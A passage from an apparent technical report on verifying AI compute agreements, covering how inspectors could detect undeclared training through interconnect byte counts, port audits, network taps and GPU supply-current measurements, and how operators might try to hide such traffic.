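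If an operator splits the example's 70-billion-parameter model into two pipeline stages on two servers, the first server sends the second about 16 KB per token. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the pair could read about 46,000 tokens per second, so the first server would send 750 MB per second, or 2.7 TB per hour. This is 750 times the prototype's threshold and slightly more than a training server sends when it exchanges gradients every 100 steps.

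Some services use one group of servers to read the user's text and another to write the answer. The first group has to send its cache to the second. A server reading 23,000 tokens per second would send about 7.5 GB of cache per second, or 27 TB per hour.

Mixture-of-experts models can produce even more. With two experts per token on other servers, as in the earlier calculation, a server reading text at full speed would need to send about 120 GB per second. This traffic would fill a 400 Gb/s NIC in both directions without long pauses, just as gradients do.

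No threshold on a single server's traffic can separate these cases from training. The destination is more informative, because expert and pipeline traffic stays among the servers that share one copy of the model. The operator could declare which servers form each group, and the verifier could count the bytes sent between groups. The NIC or network counter would need to keep a separate total for each destination. Cache transfers would also cross between groups, but mostly in one direction, from the servers that read prompts to the servers that write responses.

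## Checking that no traffic has gone uncounted

All of these comparisons assume that the meter has counted everything. One missing port can make training look like inference, so the verifier also has to audit the count. For each server, the audit has five steps:

1. List every port, NIC and cable.
2. Compare the list with the path map.
3. Read all the counters over the same period.
4. Balance the bytes.
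5. Investigate any traffic that the operator's declarations don't explain.

### Inspecting ports and cables

A server's operating system can list the devices it recognises, but the operator controls that list, and the list doesn't show where each cable goes. Inspectors therefore have to look inside the server. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors record the unique identifiers of AI chips and compare them with a declared inventory. They could do the same for NICs and drives. They would also have to follow each cable to its other end, because a host NIC might connect to a storage system or directly to another server.

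Every item on the list should match a path on the map. A card that isn't on the map may give the operator an uncounted route. If a card is on the map but missing from the server, the verifier may have the wrong map, or someone may have moved the card to another machine.

Inspectors can seal a port that the operator doesn't need, which is simpler than metering it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities. The draft also provides for resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, since a single visit shows only what was connected that day. Scher and Thiergart expect inspections and cameras to work well for checking declared network equipment. They are less confident about finding hidden communication devices but think the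 problem is solvable.

Inspectors don't have to open every server. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a formula for random checks of traffic records, which also works for servers:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a cluster has 1,250 servers, and 128 of them have an undeclared cable. Inspecting 30 servers at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of these cables. If only ten servers have such a cable, the chance falls to about 21 per cent. Both figures assume that the operator can't remove a cable before the inspectors arrive, and that the inspectors would recognise one.

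### Reading the counters

For the balance, the verifier needs running totals of bytes at these points:

- each accelerator's NVLink ports and host interface
- each NIC, including management ports
- each local drive
- the switch port at the other end of each network cable

Unlike samples of the current speed, the difference between two readings of a running total includes everything sent in between.

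The readings also have to cover the same period. At 50 GB per second, starting one counter a second late leaves out 50 GB. That is about 7 per cent of the traffic in a 15-second period, but only 0.03 per cent of the traffic in an hour. The verifier should therefore balance the bytes over an hour or more and use shorter samples to study timing.

### The byte balance for one server

Bytes that accelerators send to the host have five possible destinations:

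bytes sent to the host = kept in host memory + returned to an accelerator + discarded + written to local storage + sent out by a NIC

Data for remote storage belongs in the last term because it leaves through a NIC. The counters put bounds on most of the five terms but don't measure any of them directly.

| Destination | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Host memory | The size of the memory |
| An accelerator | Bytes that the accelerators received from the host |
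| Discarded | None, because no counter records deletion |
| Local storage | Bytes written to the drives |
| A NIC | Bytes sent by all the NICs |

Even the left side of the equation is uncertain on an H100 server, because the GPUs' PCIe counters also include direct transfers to the compute NICs. A NIC counter doesn't show whether the data it sent came from GPU memory or host memory. The amount sent to the host is therefore between the full PCIe count and that count minus everything the compute NICs sent, assuming the GPUs don't exchange data directly over PCIe.

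The CPU can also change the amount of data. It can add eight gradients together and send one result, as HFReduce does, or compress the data before sending it. It can send the same block to several servers, and network headers add bytes. An operator could claim that the CPU discarded everything it received. The balance therefore gives a range for how much accelerator data left the server, and the bottom of that range is often zero.

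The verifier can learn more by starting from the NICs and asking what each byte was for:

unexplained output = bytes sent by all NICs − declared storage traffic − declared user traffic − other declared traffic

The verifier can then test whether the declarations are realistic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that 32 servers with 256 GPUs together generate about 385,000 tokens per second of user traffic. Each token takes up about 250 bytes after the software wraps it in a standard message format. That is 96 MB per second in total, or about 11 GB per server per hour. An operator who declared several terabytes of text output per server per hour would have to explain why.

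### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator says that an eight-GPU H100 server answers users' questions with a 70-billion-parameter model. The server has 2 TB of host memory. Its counters show the following totals for one hour:

| Counter | Out | In |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, all GPUs | 1,500 TB | 1,500 TB |
| PCIe, all GPUs | 50 TB | 48 TB |
| Compute NICs | 0.001 TB | 0.001 TB |
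| Host NIC | 42 TB | 41 TB |
| Local drives | 0.5 TB read | 1 TB written |

The NVLink total is reasonable for a busy server that splits each layer of the model across eight GPUs. The compute NICs sent only 1 GB, which is below the hourly threshold in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. A verifier with only a direct-path meter would see these two totals and probably accept the operator's description.

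The host NIC sent 42 TB. The operator declares 4 TB of inference cache sent to remote storage, 0.01 TB of answers to users and 0.02 TB of logs and management data. This leaves about 38 TB unexplained. Even if headers made up a tenth of the 42 TB, about 34 TB would remain. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter training example, each server sent 278 GB per gradient exchange, so 34 TB is enough for about 120 exchanges.

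The balance doesn't prove that any of this data came from the GPUs. They sent 50 TB to the host. Up to 48 TB could have returned to them, up to 1 TB gone to the drives and up to 2 TB stayed in memory. These limits add up to 51 TB, which is more than the GPUs sent, so the operator could say that no GPU data left the server. The host NIC could have passed on the 41 TB it received, with the rest of what it sent coming from the drives and the CPU.

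Relaying data would be a strange use of an inference server, but the verifier can check whether it happened. Other machines must have sent and received any relayed data, so their counters should agree.

### Investigating the remainder

The verifier should first rule out measurement errors and then group the unexplained traffic by destination. If it all went to a storage system, the operator may have forgotten to declare a backup. If it went to other accelerator servers that also have a lot of unexplained traffic, and the servers all exchange data in both directions at regular intervals, training is a more likely explanation. The verifier can then ask to see the job or have part of it rerun under supervision.

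Even a small remainder could hide training traffic. In the example, a 10 per cent allowance for headers is 4.2 TB per hour. A server that trains with compressed exchanges every 100 steps sends only about 0.6 TB per hour, so its traffic would fit inside the allowance. The verifier should measure the headers on each type of link instead of allowing a generous percentage, and should check whether the remainder is large enough for the training method that sends the least traffic.

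A similar problem arises in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, where an operator shows that its chips spent so much time on verified work that too little was left for a forbidden training run. An operator might declare 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A verifier has to allow for this extra work, but an operator could use the allowance to hide an undeclared job.

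### Evidence from outside the operator's software

The balance check is only as reliable as the counter readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator who controls the software could report counts without measuring anything, or replay old readings from a permitted job. If the operator falsified every counter consistently, the bytes would still balance. The verifier therefore needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's software.

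| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which ports, cards and cables exist | How much data they carry |
| Network taps at the data centre's outer edge | An independent record of traffic with the outside world | Gradients exchanged inside the building |
| Network taps inside the data centre | An independent record of traffic between servers | Traffic within a server, and often within a rack |
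| Supply-current probes | Signs that a GPU is training, whichever route its data takes | How many bytes it sends, and to whom |

### Network taps

A network tap copies traffic from a cable. On optical fibre, the tap can be a splitter that diverts some of the light. Cankaya proposes taps that record the time and a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A tap that only counted bytes could be simpler.

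Cankaya's first requirement is "no bypass", meaning that all traffic into or out of a server must pass through at least one tap. Gradients routed through host memory may leave through a host NIC over the storage, user or management network, so the verifier has to tap those networks as well as the compute network.

Taps are cheapest at the outer edge of the data centre. Cankaya estimates that they would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. Even with 100 times the expected traffic, the parts for a $9.3 billion site with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for this position to stop the operator from getting a hidden job's results out. They acknowledge that it wouldn't directly prevent the job from running.

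Detecting gradients between servers requires taps inside the building, which Cankaya estimates would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent as much as the data centre. The cheapest version puts a splitter on each of the 256 optical links leaving a group of servers. An optical switch then connects one link at a time, in random order, to the recording equipment, which would observe each link for an average of 14 seconds per hour. Random sampling works well for collecting data to check later, but it only estimates total bytes and could miss a short exchange on any particular link.

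Gradients staged through the host may travel over the storage network, where Cankaya thinks taps could hash all the traffic. Cankaya's main text gives a cost of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's cost, while a calculation in the appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent. All of Cankaya's estimates cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around a tap. That security could be a large part of the real cost.

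Copper cables are harder to tap because a passive splitter doesn't work on them. The tap has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct the data and send it on. Cankaya describes two ways to do this:

- A switch maker could add a monitoring output to its chips.
- A signal-boosting chip in the cable could supply a copy of the data. Current chips of this kind add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each time the data passes through one.

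Both need a manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes tapping links such as NVLink as very difficult, and tapping the server's network connections as less difficult.

Optical taps can't replace the counters on the accelerators in systems like NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks and Google's TPU pods. The NVIDIA racks use copper for NVLink. A TPU pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire training run could take place without crossing a tap between pods.

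The operator also needs to know that a tap isn't leaking secrets. Cankaya and colleagues suggest the operator put its own splitter on the cable from the tap to the verifier. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving, so the two sides don't have to trust the same chip.

### Measuring a GPU's supply current

A GPU's power use changes during a training step. The parameter update is limited mainly by memory speed, so the GPU draws current in a different pattern than it does during the calculations before it. A probe clamped around the power cable can record these changes without help from the GPU's software.

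Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of an NVIDIA H200. The recordings covered training and inference for 17 language models, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each time using a classifier trained on the other three disguises. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which was the hardest to detect. Adding a rule that checked for the parameter update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

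Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, in which a detector learns only from recordings of work the operator has declared and raises an alarm when the current looks different. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods containing training, including disguised training. When Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference, the detector found all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

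The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and ran declared inference for only about 29 minutes. If the same rate applied to 1,024 GPUs, inspectors would receive about 116 false alarms per hour. An alarm also indicates only that work was undeclared, and that work need not involve AI. The detector was in alarm almost continuously while the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

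If the reference recordings leave out a type of permitted work, the detector may raise constant alarms, which the verifier will notice. But if they contain training, the detector may miss later training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training jobs to check that the detector responds. These test jobs should resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about, because a faulty detector may still recognise obvious training.

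Each paper tested a single GPU, and Kimpson's only AI model had 168 million parameters. Neither tested GPUs in different servers that pause to exchange gradients, so the detection rates may not apply to the training runs that an interconnect meter is meant to find. The probes also measured current only in the separate power cable, so they missed the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot.

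Total power is weaker evidence of how much work a machine did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to rule out on an A100. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. The strictest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work, reduced it to 5.9 per cent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole data centre, but uses simulated data.

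### How a count goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Missing port | A switch or another server records traffic that this server's counters don't |
| Sampling gap | Times are missing from the record, or the running total rises by more than the samples add up to |
| Counter reset | The running total falls |
| Network shared by several uses | The cable carries much more than the storage system and users received |
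| False readings | The counters disagree with a tap or with another machine's counters |

A counter reset erases the bytes counted since the last reading. The verifier can then calculate only the maximum traffic that could be missing, by multiplying the link's speed by the time since that reading. For a 50 GB per second NIC, the maximum is 750 GB if the last reading was 15 seconds earlier, and 180 TB if it was an hour earlier. More frequent readings lower this maximum.

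A counter can also return to zero when it passes its maximum value. At 50 GB per second, a 32-bit byte counter does so about every 0.09 seconds, which makes it useless for this purpose. A 64-bit counter takes more than 11 years to do so.

Sharing a network makes the traffic total harder to interpret but no less accurate. Cankaya notes that some data centres keep storage and management traffic on separate networks, while others send both through the same switches. Separate networks are easier to audit because the verifier can tell from the cable what kind of traffic to expect. On a shared network, the verifier has to rely on totals for each destination and compare them with the recipients' counts.

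The verifier can look for missing ports and faulty counters by asking the operator to send a known amount of data, such as 1 TB, along each path on the map. Every counter on the path should rise by at least that amount, and no other counter should show an unexplained increase. A dishonest operator could report accurate readings during the test and false ones afterwards, so the verifier should also compare the counter readings with readings from taps at times that the operator can't predict.
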